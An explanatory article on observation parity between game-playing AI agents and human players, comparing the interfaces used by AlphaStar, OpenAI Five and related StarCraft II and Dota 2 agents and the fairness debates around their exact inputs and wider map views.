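# Observation parity between game-playing agents and human players

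## What does it mean for an agent and a human to see the same game?

Observation parity is the condition that a game-playing agent gets no more information about a game than a human player does, and gets it no more easily or precisely. An agent is a computer program that picks its own moves. Chess meets this condition almost automatically, since both sides see the whole board. In a video game, the human looks at a monitor, but the game stores the position and health of everything as numbers. Whoever connects an agent to the game must decide which numbers the agent receives, how precise they are and how late they arrive. Those decisions make up the agent's observation channel.

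Much of the debate about parity concerns StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game from Blizzard Entertainment. Two players mine resources, construct buildings and raise armies, and a player with no buildings left loses. The game has no turns. At the faster of its two usual speeds, it updates 22.4 times a second, whether or not anyone has decided what to do. In 2017 Blizzard and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opened the game to research programs. The paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) describes the interface for these programs and the partial view that makes the game hard. Players look at the map through a local camera and typically see only the parts where they have units.

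The game state is the complete set of facts at one instant, including both armies. No player sees all of it, and the information a player does receive at that instant is called an observation.

### One moment in a match

Suppose a player's Marines (basic infantry) are fighting in the middle of the map. The viewport, or camera, shows her the fight in detail, but it covers only a small part of the map, and she has to move it to see the rest. The minimap in the corner of her screen shows the whole map, marking positions but giving few details. While she steers the Marines, a red dot appears on the minimap at the edge of her own base.

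The dot is a Medivac, an enemy transport aircraft, that has come within sight range of her buildings. To identify it, she has to notice the dot, click on the minimap to move the viewport there, and look. A bar above the aircraft shows its approximate health, and clicking on the aircraft shows the number, say 112 out of 150. If all this takes her a second and a half, the game updates about 34 times in that period, while the Marines keep fighting without her input.

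Other facts are hidden from her however long she looks. The fog of war hides enemy activity outside the sight range of her units and buildings, so the tanks behind the next ridge do not appear on her screen or minimap. She cannot tell how many soldiers the Medivac carries. An enemy barracks that her scout passed two minutes ago remains on the map only as a dimmed image, which the game does not update until one of her units sees the building again.

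An agent may receive the same moment as a list with one entry per unit. The Medivac's entry gives its type, owner, coordinates, direction and health (112). Entries for every Marine at the front and every worker in the base arrive in the same message, without the agent moving a camera or clicking on anything. The tanks are missing from its list too, and so is the Medivac's cargo.

### Units as a list, as layers or as a picture

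That list is one of three formats in which a program can observe StarCraft II, and *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) compares them. The list comes from the raw interface, whose name doesn't refer to raw pixels, and contains all the information about each unit that is visible to the player. Docs.rs' *Struct Unit*, a listing of Blizzard's data format, includes 44 game fields for a single unit. Health, shield, energy and facing are floating-point numbers, which can hold fractions. A tag field identifies each individual unit, so the agent never has to work out which of twelve identical Marines is wounded.

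The raw interface removes the steps a human takes to get this information. The agent does not select units or move the camera, and it gives orders to units by their tags. PySC2, DeepMind's Python library for the game, has an optional setting that limits the list to what the current camera position would show.

Feature layers preserve the screen's spatial layout but omit the artwork. Each layer is a grid whose cells hold the value of one property at that location, such as unit type, health, owner, visibility or terrain height. Vinyals and colleagues provide one set of layers for the minimap and another for the screen, which covers the viewport. Both sets include owner and visibility, but only the screen set includes unit type and health. To identify a unit that appears only on the minimap, an agent must therefore move its camera, as a human player must.

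The grid also rounds positions. The camera spans 24 of the game's distance units and a Marine is about three quarters of a unit wide, so on a grid of 64 by 64 cells the Marine is two cells across, and finer detail about its position tends to get lost. The designers played the game in this form and found that 64 cells a side were enough for a person to pick out and control small units individually. The layers also remove perspective. The retail game tilts its camera, so more ground is visible at the back of the scene than at the front, whereas the layers show the scene from directly above. An agent therefore sees a little more than a human at the front edge and a little less at the back.

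Rendered pixels show the game with its perspective, animation and overlapping objects, so the agent has to learn that a certain patch of colour is a Medivac. In 2017 this format was only planned, but later versions of the software include it. PySC2's rendered picture still leaves out the panels around the playing area. Much of their content is supplied as numbers instead (minerals in stock, idle workers, the health of selected units), because PySC2's designers do not expect agents to learn to read small text. An agent that plays "from pixels" may therefore still receive directly some information that a human has to read off the screen.

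### The observation function

To say what is equal and what is not, it helps to have a notation. Choi (2020), in *AlphaStar*, a thesis on DeepMind's StarCraft II agent of that name, models such games as a partially observable Markov decision process. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a reward, a set of possible observations, and an observation function:

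O(o | s′, a) = Pr(o | s′, a)

Here a is the action the player has just taken and s′ is the resulting state. The function gives the probability that the player then receives the observation o. The player never observes s′ directly and must choose the next action based on the history of observations and actions so far.

The formula includes the action because looking is an action. When the player in the scene moves her viewport to the base, her next observation changes even though both armies stay where they were. The function yields probabilities, so it can also account for mistakes, since the same state, looked at in the same way, can produce different impressions on different occasions.

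With this in hand, "seeing the same game" comes apart into three standards of very different strength.

*Equal information* requires that the agent's observations contain only permitted information, which is everything a human player could find out under the rules by looking, moving the view and clicking, given unlimited time. If a human could not tell two states apart this way, such as one in which an enemy Medivac is empty and one in which it carries eight Marines, any given observation must be as likely for the agent in one state as in the other. This standard is generous because nobody plays with unlimited time, yet it allows the agent, at each instant, everything a human could have gathered if the game were paused.

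*Equal effort* requires the agent to spend as much time and take the same actions as a human to learn each fact. The agent's observation function must therefore depend on its viewing actions as the human's does. The number 112 should never appear in o before the agent has spent the time and taken the actions a human needs to see it, here a camera move and a click.

*Equal error* concerns the spread of the function. Given the same state and the same viewing actions, the agent should blur, misjudge or overlook things about as often as a human does. This standard is awkward to apply because the errors come from the player's perception, such as misjudging a health bar at a glance or missing a dot, and not from the monitor, which shows 112 to anyone who clicks. Imposing equal error therefore requires treating human perception as part of "observation" and measuring people's errors so that the agent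 can match them.

The agent's list satisfies equal information, because the player could have inspected the Medivac and the list leaves out the tanks and the cargo. It fails equal cost, because the 112 always appears in the list, wherever the camera points, and the agent doesn't have to click to see it. It also fails equal error, because the list gives exact values for the Medivac and for the health of every Marine in a fight, while the player has to follow the fight by watching a dozen health bars shrink at once.

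*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source StarCraft II agent of the same name that observes the attributes of visible units, a spatial map, overall statistics and its own last action, but nothing inside the fog. Its designers extended PySC2 to extract more unit attributes, arguing that the same information can be "acquired by human players in the game". They claim only that the information is equal. They acknowledge that they also removed the camera constraint to make learning easier, as the demonstration version of AlphaStar had done.

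How far each format goes towards each standard, with the fog in force, comes out roughly as follows.

| Format | Equal information | Equal cost | Equal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw interface, no camera limit | Yes | No | No |
| Raw interface, camera limit on | Yes | In part: camera moves cost actions, exact values need no click | No |
| Feature layers | Nearly: the straight-down view covers slightly different ground | In part, for the same reason | No: the grid rounds positions, but not as an eye does |
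| Rendered pixels | Yes | Nearly: the agent must move the camera and select units | Not by itself: the picture matches, the reader does not |

### Permitted and privileged information

Getting a fact with less effort than a human needs is different from having privileged information, which no player could obtain under the rules. Game programs have long used privileged information. StarCraft II's built-in computer opponent has ten difficulty levels, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the top three cheat, through extra resources or privileged vision. An agent that reads 112 off a visible Medivac has an advantage, perhaps a large one, but the human could have collected that fact too. The two problems need different remedies. A filter that removes every hidden unit from the agent's list cures privileged vision completely, but the agent still gets the remaining facts without effort.

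The raw interface restricts information field by field. Comments in Docs.rs' *sc2 0.3.3*, a third-party programming library for the game, mark a unit's orders and passengers as valid only for the player's own units, which is why the agent's list did not include the cargo. They also mark health, shield and energy as unset for "snapshots", the dimmed images that units leave behind in the fog. An agent can therefore lose as well as gain access to information during a match. It could read the barracks' health while the scout was there, but it cannot now.

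The opponent's race (one of three factions, each with its own units) can also be hidden at first. A player may ask for a random race, and Choi explains that the other side is not told at the start which one was assigned. The race becomes permitted information once a scout finds the first building.

Some fields are harder to classify under the definition above. The list includes the time left until a weapon can fire again. The standard screen doesn't show this for a Marine, but a patient observer could estimate it fairly well by timing the firing animation. The definition permits that estimate. Whether it also permits the exact figure depends on how literally one takes "unlimited time", so a cautious designer would leave the figure out or round it.

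Privileged information also has a legitimate use in training, so its presence in an agent's specification can be misleading. PySC2 has an option that adds the opponent's unit counts and upgrades to the data, and a full count is privileged whenever the fog hides some of those units. Choi lists "privileged baselines" among the techniques used to train AlphaStar. A baseline is an estimate of how well a game is going, which the training procedure compares with what actually happened. If only that estimate uses the hidden facts, the agent doesn't need them after training and sees no more during a match. A privileged field therefore affects parity only if it feeds the agent's choice of action in play.

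### Why the view needs a rule of its own

Reinforcement learning, the method behind many of these agents, adjusts an agent's behaviour to raise its expected reward. In StarCraft II, the ultimate reward depends only on whether the agent wins, ties or loses, so a win from watching two fronts at once earns the same reward as a win from better planning. Training will therefore tend to teach the agent to exploit any advantage that its limits leave open, even if nobody intended it to.

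Choi makes the general point with chess. Without a clock, the game becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, and with only a microsecond for everything, it becomes a test of writing fast code. The pieces move by the same rules in both cases, but a win demonstrates a different ability. He also says that researchers had given little thought to how agents connect to games, and that those who argued an agent was fair mostly discussed reaction times. Some developers, including those behind OpenAI Five, an agent for the game Dota 2, also discussed hiding what humans cannot see.

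Limits on action are easier to state than limits on observation. In their experiments, Vinyals and colleagues let the agent act once every eight updates, or about 180 actions per minute, which they considered reasonable for an intermediate player. This cap restricts how often the agent may choose a but leaves O unchanged. An agent using the raw interface under the same cap would still get its full list, with exact health values, each time it observed. An instruction to "play within human limits" therefore has to specify what the agent can observe as well as how it can act.

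How strict the specification should be depends on what the match is supposed to prove. A claim that a program can beat people without seeing through the fog requires only equal information. A claim that it plans better than they do also requires equal cost, because Choi counts gathering information, including by moving the camera, as one of several tasks that compete for a player's attention. A player who never has to look has more attention for the other tasks. Equal error is the most contestable of the three, since sharp perception is arguably part of skill and no tournament handicaps a human for good eyesight. But even people with the best eyesight have to estimate the health of a dozen Marines from a dozen moving bars, and an agent that receives the twelve numbers has skipped that task rather than performed it better.

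## What does an agent gain from exact numbers?

In Valve's game Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own spells. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk towards the enemy base throughout the game, and heroes collect gold by killing them.

OpenAI Five consists of five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the AI laboratory OpenAI trained the network and lists every number it received during play. Readers can use this list to check, field by field, what the agent knew exactly and what its human opponents had to estimate.

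### What OpenAI Five receives

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five observes and acts on every fourth frame, so it gets 7.5 observations a second. Each observation holds about 16,000 values, of which 1,200 are categories, such as a unit's type, and 14,534 are quantities or yes-or-no answers. For comparison, "Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives about a thousand values for a chess position and about six thousand for a Go position.

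Most of the values describe units. The observation can include up to 189 units, such as heroes, creeps and buildings, and gives each one's position in three dimensions, facing angle, speed, attack damage, resistance to physical attacks and maximum health. It also gives each unit's remaining health over the last 16 steps, or about two seconds. For heroes, it adds magic resistance, mana (the energy that spells use up) and the rates at which health and mana recover. Abilities and items are listed with their cooldowns, the time before a hero can use them again.

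Other values are calculated for the agent, while a person watching the screen has to judge them by eye. Each unit's entry contains its exact distance from the agent's own hero and the time until a projectile from that unit arrives. Each hero's entry also counts the creeps and heroes standing in a line between that hero and the agent's own. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot* made the same point about distances when an earlier OpenAI bot, which played one against one, beat a champion. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), the five-hero version could also calculate the precise range of its attacks, which human teams cannot do.

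The fog of war applies to the agent too. Units in the fog drop out of the observation, but an enemy hero's last visible entry stays, along with the time since the team last saw the hero. A few fields hold facts that aren't on the screen but that a player could estimate, such as the time since a unit last attacked. A script estimates these from visible data and passes the estimates to the network. This is one answer to the problem of StarCraft II's weapon timer, since the estimates use only permitted information, though the agent doesn't have to make them itself.

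Humans also see some things that the agent does not. Until shortly before June 2018, the observation left out shrapnel zones, areas where projectiles fall on enemies. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent learned to walk out of an active zone, because it could see its health falling, but did not learn to avoid entering one. The final version of the observation includes area spells near the hero. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that small pieces of information are still missing. In a crowd, for instance, the agent receives data on only as many creeps as the observation has room for, starting with those closest to its team's heroes.

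### What the same facts cost a human

In Dota 2, as in StarCraft II, a human player sees a health bar and has to click for the number. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, point out that she must do this for each unit, and for attack values as well as health. She also has to click to see other parts of the map and temporary effects on a unit. If each click and reading takes half a second, checking five enemy heroes takes two and a half seconds. By the end, the first reading is two seconds old, or 15 observations out of date.

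| Question in a fight | What OpenAI Five receives | What a human does |
|---|---|---|
| Can this spell kill? | Exact hit points, resistances and recovery rates | Judges a bar, or clicks for the numbers |
| Is the target in range? | Exact distance to every visible unit | Judges the gap by eye |
| Is my spell ready? | Exact cooldown, and a list of actions without the unavailable ones | Glances at the spell's icon |
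| Is this unit losing health quickly? | Hit points over the last two seconds | Watches the bar shrink |

Irpan (2018), in *Dota 2 Five*, noticed that each agent can also use changes in exact values to work out what its teammates are doing. If a teammate's mana has just dropped and the cooldown on one of its spells has just gone up, the teammate has cast that spell. Irpan had expected the five networks to need some communication to work together, but they send each other no messages. He found their teamwork less surprising given such detailed inputs.

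### How exactness affects a decision

In a threshold decision, the right choice depends on whether a quantity is above or below some limit. Examples are judging whether a spell can kill and whether a target is in range. A simple model shows when an exact reading of that quantity helps.

Suppose a spell deals D points of damage and the target has h points of health, so the spell kills if h is at most D. A player who cannot read h exactly forms an estimate, h + e, where the error e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. She casts the spell if her estimate is D or less. If h is below D, she goes wrong when she overestimates it by more than D − h. If h is above D, she goes wrong when she underestimates it by at least h − D. The normal curve is symmetrical, so the same formula covers both cases:

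P(misjudging) = Φ(−|h − D| / s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In this model, an agent that receives h and D exactly has no error, so it never misjudges.

As an invented example, suppose the spell deals 300 damage and the player's error has a standard deviation of 30. If she is also unsure of the damage, with an independent error of standard deviation 40, the combined error has a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50.

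| Target's health | Gap to the threshold | Chance of misjudging, s = 30 | Chance of misjudging, s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 295 | 5 | 43% | 46% |
| 285 | 15 | 31% | 38% |
| 270 | 30 | 16% | 27% |
| 240 | 60 | 2% | 12% |
| 180 | 120 | under 0.01% | 0.8% |

Exact numbers therefore help mainly in close cases. At 285 health, the player with s = 30 is wrong almost a third of the time, but at 240 she is almost never wrong. If the target's health is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 600, she misjudges about 4% of the time overall. That average is proportional to s.

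The human player can also wait to cast until the target's health looks like 240 or less. She will then waste the spell on a target with just over 300 health only about 2% of the time. But she will also miss most of the close kills, because she will cast only about 7% of the time when the target has 285 health. The agent can take all of those kills. Against a careful human, then, the agent's advantage may come less from making fewer mistakes than from making attacks that she would not risk.

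Exact numbers help more when several heroes have to agree. If two human players estimate the health of a target that has 285, with independent errors and s = 30 for each, they reach opposite conclusions 43% of the time. One may then attack while the other holds back. The five copies of OpenAI Five all receive the same health number. They can still choose differently because each has its own memory and controls a different hero, but not because one misread a health bar.

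The model leaves out much of Dota 2. Resistance reduces damage, and healing and recovery raise the target's health while other heroes are lowering it. Spells take time to cast and some take time to arrive, so the outcome depends on the target's health at impact. A player can look at the health bar twice, and her error will depend on how many hit points each part of the bar represents. OpenAI Five receives several of these quantities as numbers, including resistances, recovery rates and each unit's recent health history. Adding them to the model would probably widen the gap, because the human would have more things to misjudge.

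The same formula applies to range, with distance in place of health. It mostly does not apply to readiness, at least for a player's own spells. The screen clearly shows whether a spell is ready, so the human makes few errors and the agent saves only the time it takes to glance at the screen. The agent does not even need to read the cooldown field, because hand-written filters remove unavailable actions before the network chooses. Among other things, these filters check whether a spell or item is on cooldown and whether a valid target is nearby. In the games against OG, they left an average of 8.1 main actions to choose from.

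### Exact numbers still have to be used well

The last hit in Dota is a clear example of a threshold decision. A last hit is the blow that kills a creep, and the hero who lands it gets the gold. The hero must strike when the creep's health is no more than the damage of one blow, but before someone else kills it.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the laboratory's one-against-one bot made about 97 last hits in ten minutes, out of a theoretical maximum of 101. OpenAI extrapolated this figure because the bot destroyed the enemy tower before ten minutes were up. A bot that OpenAI's engineers had programmed by hand for the same game interface made 70, even with no opponent. Both bots could read exact health values through that interface, so the difference presumably lies in how well each program used them.

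In June 2018, OpenAI Five received every creep's exact health, yet Blitz, a professional commentator, put its last-hitting at about the median for Dota players. The result may partly reflect strategy rather than bad judgement, since OpenAI also noted that the agent gave up some gold to pursue larger objectives. But it shows that exact inputs don't guarantee superhuman results, even on a task where they should help most.

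In August 2018 the agent lost two games to top players (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018), and eight months later it beat the world champions. It had exact inputs both times, so exact inputs alone cannot explain the improvement, though they may have helped it in all of these games.

### The dispute over fairness

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, told The Register that the numbers the lab's agent received in 2018 let it "see all pieces of information that a human is allowed to see". He added that human players can scroll around the map, check the minimap and select units with keys, so knowing the state of the game is a basic skill for them.

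Brockman's claim largely holds if the standard is equal information. The observation leaves out units in the fog, and Berner and colleagues report that they took care to include only information a human could obtain. Some fields come close to breaking that rule, such as the cooldown field for the abilities of all ten heroes, including the enemy's. A player can work out an enemy's cooldown by seeing the enemy cast a spell and counting, but the field would break the rule if it also reflected spells cast out of sight.

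Even when an agent has access to the same information as a human player, it can get that information with less effort. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2018 announcement that its agent "instantly sees" positions, health and inventories that humans have to check manually. The agent and the human also make different mistakes, because the human judges a shrinking bar while the agent's network receives a hit-point count.

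The best-known criticism came from Matthew Gault in Motherboard, a technology publication. Slashdot repeated his article's headline, *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*. According to Canaan and colleagues, Gault noted that tournaments had disqualified people for using programmable mice, and he compared OpenAI Five to a whole team with such mice and telepathy. He wanted the agent to learn from the picture on the screen.

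If cheating means seeing what the rules hide, the charge fails. The telepathy is not literal either. Dota 2 shares vision among teammates, so the five networks receive nearly the same observation and pass nothing between them. Human teammates share that vision too, but each has to notice what matters and tell the others. Gault's complaint is a fair one about cost and error. A human player who ran a program that displayed every unit's exact health and distance would presumably be in as much trouble as one with a programmable mouse. (The mouse comparison itself, like complaints about the agent's near-instant interruptions of enemy spells, concerns action more than observation.)

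Berner and colleagues go further than Brockman. They accept that the agent gets everything at once while humans have to click, but they do not believe this significantly biases the comparison with human players. They offer no measurement of the advantage to support this. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, had suggested that the effect was large. He argued that a StarCraft player commands a whole army and can always use more actions, whereas a Dota player controls one hero and soon runs out of useful actions. In Dota 2, he thought, precise movement and knowing health bars "down to a single hit point" are what count. This was informed speculation, because OpenAI had not yet published the bot's inputs and Irpan said that he did not play Dota himself.

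In 2018 Irpan called the agent's ability to observe the game "well beyond any human capability" but, in the same passage, said this was totally okay. His 2017 post helps explain how he could hold both views. It separated two reasons for building game-playing programs: to prove that computers can beat people and to develop new learning methods. Exact inputs do little harm to research on learning methods, though they weaken a claim to have beaten people at the same task.

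### Why OpenAI did not use the screen

One of OpenAI's two reasons for supplying numbers instead of pixels was that it wanted to study strategy and high-level decisions, and reading an image is a different problem. Canaan and colleagues sympathise, arguing that work on the rest of a video game would stall if researchers had to solve computer vision before any result counted. They would accept results from structured data first and expect later work to repeat them with less favourable inputs. They also doubt that pixels would give agents and people an equal view, since an agent could still measure distances on the screen more accurately than a person.

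The second reason was the computing power needed to draw the game. Berner and colleagues estimated that drawing every frame in every training game would multiply the project's computing needs many times over, and the 2018 announcement put the requirement at thousands of graphics processors. That figure is plausible. In 2018 the agent played 180 years' worth of games against itself each day, about 65,700 times faster than real time. At 7.5 observations a second, that is roughly 490,000 images a second. If one graphics processor could draw 200 a second (an assumed rate), drawing them all would take nearly 2,500 processors, and five times as many if each hero needed its own view. The whole training system at that time used 256. It ran the games on ordinary processors without drawing them, and OpenAI had already disabled most of the game's drawing commands for the 2017 bot.

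The network would also have had more data to process if it had read the screen. Irpan compared the agent's 20,000 numbers with a small colour image, 256 pixels on each side. The numbers take up 80,000 bytes if each uses four, and the image takes up about 200,000. A full high-definition screen takes up about 6.2 million, and the network would have had to learn to recognise heroes, bars and digits in it.

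The computation needed to render pixels is a good reason not to train from them, but it does not explain why the numbers were exact. Rounding each health value to the nearest twentieth of a bar, or adding a random error to each distance, requires no rendering and almost no computation. OpenAI could have used these methods to bring the agent's observation errors closer to a human's, although it would first have needed to know how large human errors are.

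### Has anyone measured the advantage?

Researchers could measure the advantage of exact numbers directly by blurring them, retraining the agent and counting how many more games it lost. Nobody appears to have published such a test for an agent of this kind. Berner and colleagues explain that their experiments were too large and expensive for them to investigate every detail of the system. They settled many details, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests.

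Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) provide the nearest evidence in *SMACv2*, a study of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. They hid inputs completely instead of blurring them. They first trained agents with QMIX, a method that learns to estimate how much reward the team can still expect, and then trained a second model to reproduce those estimates with some inputs set to zero. If hiding an input made the reproduction much worse, the agents' estimates depended on it.

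In the original set of battles, known as SMAC, the inputs mattered little. Each scenario always begins with the same units in the same kind of position, so agents can largely memorise what to do and gain little from exact numbers. With everything hidden except the time elapsed, the error was between 5% and 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle, and peaked at about 15%. Some agents that received only their own identity and the time won as often as agents with full inputs, though this approach failed completely on four of the maps.

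Ellis and colleagues then built a new version with random teams and starting positions. Hiding everything in this version raised the error in reproduced estimates by at least 12% of the average estimate, compared with at most 7% in the original battles. Enemy health was the most important input in every scenario they tested, and it stayed important throughout the battle. The threshold model would predict this, because a unit's remaining health determines how many more shots it takes to kill it. But the experiment does not show how precise the health value has to be. An agent that knew health only to the nearest quarter might do almost as well as one that knew it exactly. The error also cannot be converted into a number of lost games.

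Another of their experiments does report win rates, but it hides whole enemies. In the harshest setting, once one unit has spotted an enemy, no other unit can ever observe it. Agents in that setting struggled to reach even modest win rates, while agents that could observe every enemy in sight nearly mastered some battles.

To get this result, Ellis and colleagues had to remove a filter that let a unit attack only targets in range. With the filter in place, hiding the enemies made little difference. They think the filter encouraged agents to favour attacking, because attacks were available only when they could succeed. The list of available actions also showed a unit which enemies were in range. OpenAI Five's filters reveal similar information about nearby targets and cooldowns, so anyone who blurred its distances and cooldowns would also have to change the filters.

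## What does an agent gain from seeing more of the map at once?

A human StarCraft II player can read a unit's health only while the unit is on her screen, so her information about the rest of the map gets older until she looks there again. An agent using the raw interface with no camera limit doesn't have this problem. DeepMind built its agent AlphaStar both with and without a camera, so most of the evidence on how much the wider view helps comes from AlphaStar.

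### What a movable viewport costs

Suppose a player has n places to watch, such as her bases, her army and a scout, and she looks at each in turn for t seconds. A full round takes nt seconds. Each place is on her screen for t of those seconds, so in every round it goes unseen in detail for

(n − 1)t seconds

A player who cycles through five places, looking at each for 0.8 seconds, is away from each one for 3.2 seconds at a time, during which the game updates about 72 times. If something happens at one of the five places at a random moment, there is a four in five chance that she is looking elsewhere, and she then takes another 1.6 seconds on average to return.

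The 0.8 seconds is an assumption, and it is fairly short. In its January 2019 announcement of AlphaStar, DeepMind reported that two professional players "switched context" about 30 times a minute, or once every two seconds. That count may miss quick glances, so the true figure for a professional could lie between the two columns below.

| Places to watch | Time unseen per round, 0.8-second looks | Time unseen per round, 2-second looks |
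|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 s | 2 s |
| 3 | 1.6 s | 4 s |
| 5 | 3.2 s | 8 s |
| 8 | 5.6 s | 14 s |

Real players look at some places more often than others. A player in a battle might return to her army after every look elsewhere: army, first base, army, second base, and so on. If each look lasts 0.8 seconds, the army is never off her screen for more than 0.8 seconds at a time, but each of the other four places goes unseen for 5.6 seconds, compared with 3.2 if she cycled through all five in turn. She can shorten one gap only by lengthening others, because the viewport shows one place at a time.

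An agent without a camera does not face this trade-off. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) also notes that such an agent spends no actions on looking around and can more easily control units that are far apart at the same time. He thinks the first version of AlphaStar used this second ability to great effect.

### What the minimap and alerts give back

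The formula overstates the human's problem, because she does not have to check every place in turn. She can watch the minimap for movement, and the game alerts her when an enemy attacks her units. If nothing has changed at four of her five places, she can skip them, so n is effectively the number of places where something is happening. When only one thing happens at a time, she loses little more than the time she needs to notice the dot and move her view, which was a second and a half for the Medivac.

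Until a player looks at that part of the map, a dot on the minimap could be a harmless scout or the first of several transports. An alert comes only after the attack has begun, and it does not show whether her units are winning.

The minimap and alerts also help less when several things happen at once. If an opponent attacks in three places, the minimap marks all three, but the player can view only one in detail. If the player looks at each fight in turn for 0.8 seconds, each goes unseen for 1.6 seconds between looks. Splitting an opponent's attention this way is a strategy, and it is much less effective against an agent that receives all three fights in the same message.

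DeepMind's researchers later accepted this point. In their 2019 AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues listed viewing the entire map at once among the "superhuman capabilities" of earlier StarCraft programs. They wrote that such capabilities make comparisons with humans hard and invalidate certain strategies.

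### AlphaStar's two interfaces in January 2019

In December 2018 AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind kept the results secret until it showed the matches in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. TLO did not play the race he uses professionally. MaNa did play his, Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

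In these ten games, AlphaStar used the raw interface without a camera, which DeepMind described in its announcement as "effectively playing with a zoomed out view of the game". The fog of war still applied, but the agent could see everything outside it at once.

DeepMind argued that the agent nevertheless had an implicit focus of attention, because it switched context about as often as the two professionals did. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a count of context switches presumably reflects where a player acts, while the viewport limits what a player sees. An agent could send all its orders to one battle for ten seconds while reading the health of every worker in its bases, and would notice at once if something there needed an order.

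After the ten games, DeepMind developed a version with a camera. It had to choose when and where to move its view, saw only what was on the screen, and could act only on locations in view. To compare the interfaces, DeepMind trained two new agents, one on the raw interface and one with the camera. Both began by imitating human games and then trained against the AlphaStar league, a pool of earlier agents.

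After seven days of training, both new agents had passed 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. DeepMind described the camera agent as "almost as strong" as the raw-interface agent. It concluded that AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa through better decisions, not because of the raw interface or faster clicking.

During the broadcast, MaNa played one live game against a prototype that used the camera and had trained for just seven days. MaNa won.

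### Why one game cannot isolate the camera's effect

AlphaStar won ten games without a camera and then lost one with a camera, but that one loss is very little evidence for or against DeepMind's claim that the two versions were about equally strong. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), a critique that draws on a small-scale reproduction of the agent, compares these results and argues that the loss contradicted the claim.

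AlphaStar won five games against MaNa and then lost one, but the loss may have come last by chance. If the camera had made no difference and all six games had the same odds, a single loss would have fallen in the last game one time in six. The 5–0 result also doesn't show that the first agents were unbeatable. An agent that beats MaNa 87% of the time wins five games in a row only about half the time, and one that beats him 55% of the time does so in one match out of twenty.

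Besides using a camera, the prototype had trained for only seven days, while the league that produced MaNa's earlier opponents had run for 14. Korzekwa thinks the missing week mattered, and notes that the prototype had about as much training as the agents that had faced TLO. The agents that beat MaNa won 94% of their training games against those agents, according to win rates that DeepMind published.

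DeepMind's ratings complicate his argument. The camera prototype trained against opponents that were already strong, whereas the original agents had started in a league of beginners, so it may have learned faster. DeepMind's chart of the original league puts the agents' victory over MaNa at nearly 7,000 MMR, while the prototype passed 7,000. If the prototype on the leaderboard was the one MaNa faced, it was no weaker by DeepMind's measure than the agents that had beaten him.

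But that measure comes from games between agents. A flaw that all the agents share doesn't lower any of their ratings, yet a human who finds it can win repeatedly. In his sixth game against AlphaStar, MaNa harassed the agent's base, and its army responded badly. Korzekwa could not rule out that the agents that had beaten MaNa would have been vulnerable to the same tactic. Liu adds that MaNa kept an Observer, an invisible scouting unit, in AlphaStar's base and used what it saw to plan his attack. A wider view would not have revealed the Observer, because the agent needed a unit that detects invisible enemies.

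Even so, Korzekwa suspects that the camera contributed to the loss. The prototype seemed less able than its predecessors to handle events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its army. One would expect both from a player that has to remember distant places instead of seeing them. But this is his impression from watching, and an agent with too little training might also have kept its army together.

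A fair test would train two agents equally, one on each interface, and have them play many games against the same people. Distinguishing an 80% win rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 80 games on each interface, and DeepMind had one game with the camera interface.

### The camera in the *Nature* version

In October 2019 DeepMind described a new version of AlphaStar in *Nature*. It played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, and used an in-game camera in every game there. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, told Rock Paper Shotgun that he wanted the agent to make real-time decisions such as where to focus its camera.

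The camera covers a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. On a square map 128 units wide, that is about 4% of the area, so a player would need at least 26 views to cover the whole map. If the player spent 0.8 seconds on each view, every spot would go unseen for 20 seconds per round. In practice most of the map needs no watching, but a whole-map view covers all of it at once.

Even with a camera, the agent receives a list of up to 512 units and other objects and a simplified overview of the map, not a picture. The camera's position determines how much the list reveals about enemy units. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the list gives only the owner, position and "display type" of an enemy unit outside the camera view. The display type marks, for example, the snapshot of a building in the fog. The list omits the unit's type, health, shields, energy, weapon cooldown and temporary effects.

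| | Inside the camera view | Outside the camera view |
|---|---|---|
| Visible enemy unit | All the attributes a human could learn, and a few that humans must infer | Owner, display type and position |
| Cloaked enemy unit | In the list, but with most details missing unless the agent has a detector | Not in the list |
| Agent's own unit | All attributes | All attributes |
| Selecting own units | Possible | Possible |
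| Targeting a particular unit | Possible | Not possible |
| Targeting a location | Possible | Possible, except for some actions such as constructing a building |

In the earlier example, a player's Marines are fighting in the middle of the map when a Medivac arrives at her base. With its camera on the Marines, this AlphaStar would learn about as much from its list as she learns from the red dot, which is that something belonging to the enemy is at the edge of the base. It would have to move its camera there to find out that it is a Medivac with 112 health. The camera therefore brings back much of the work of looking at enemy units.

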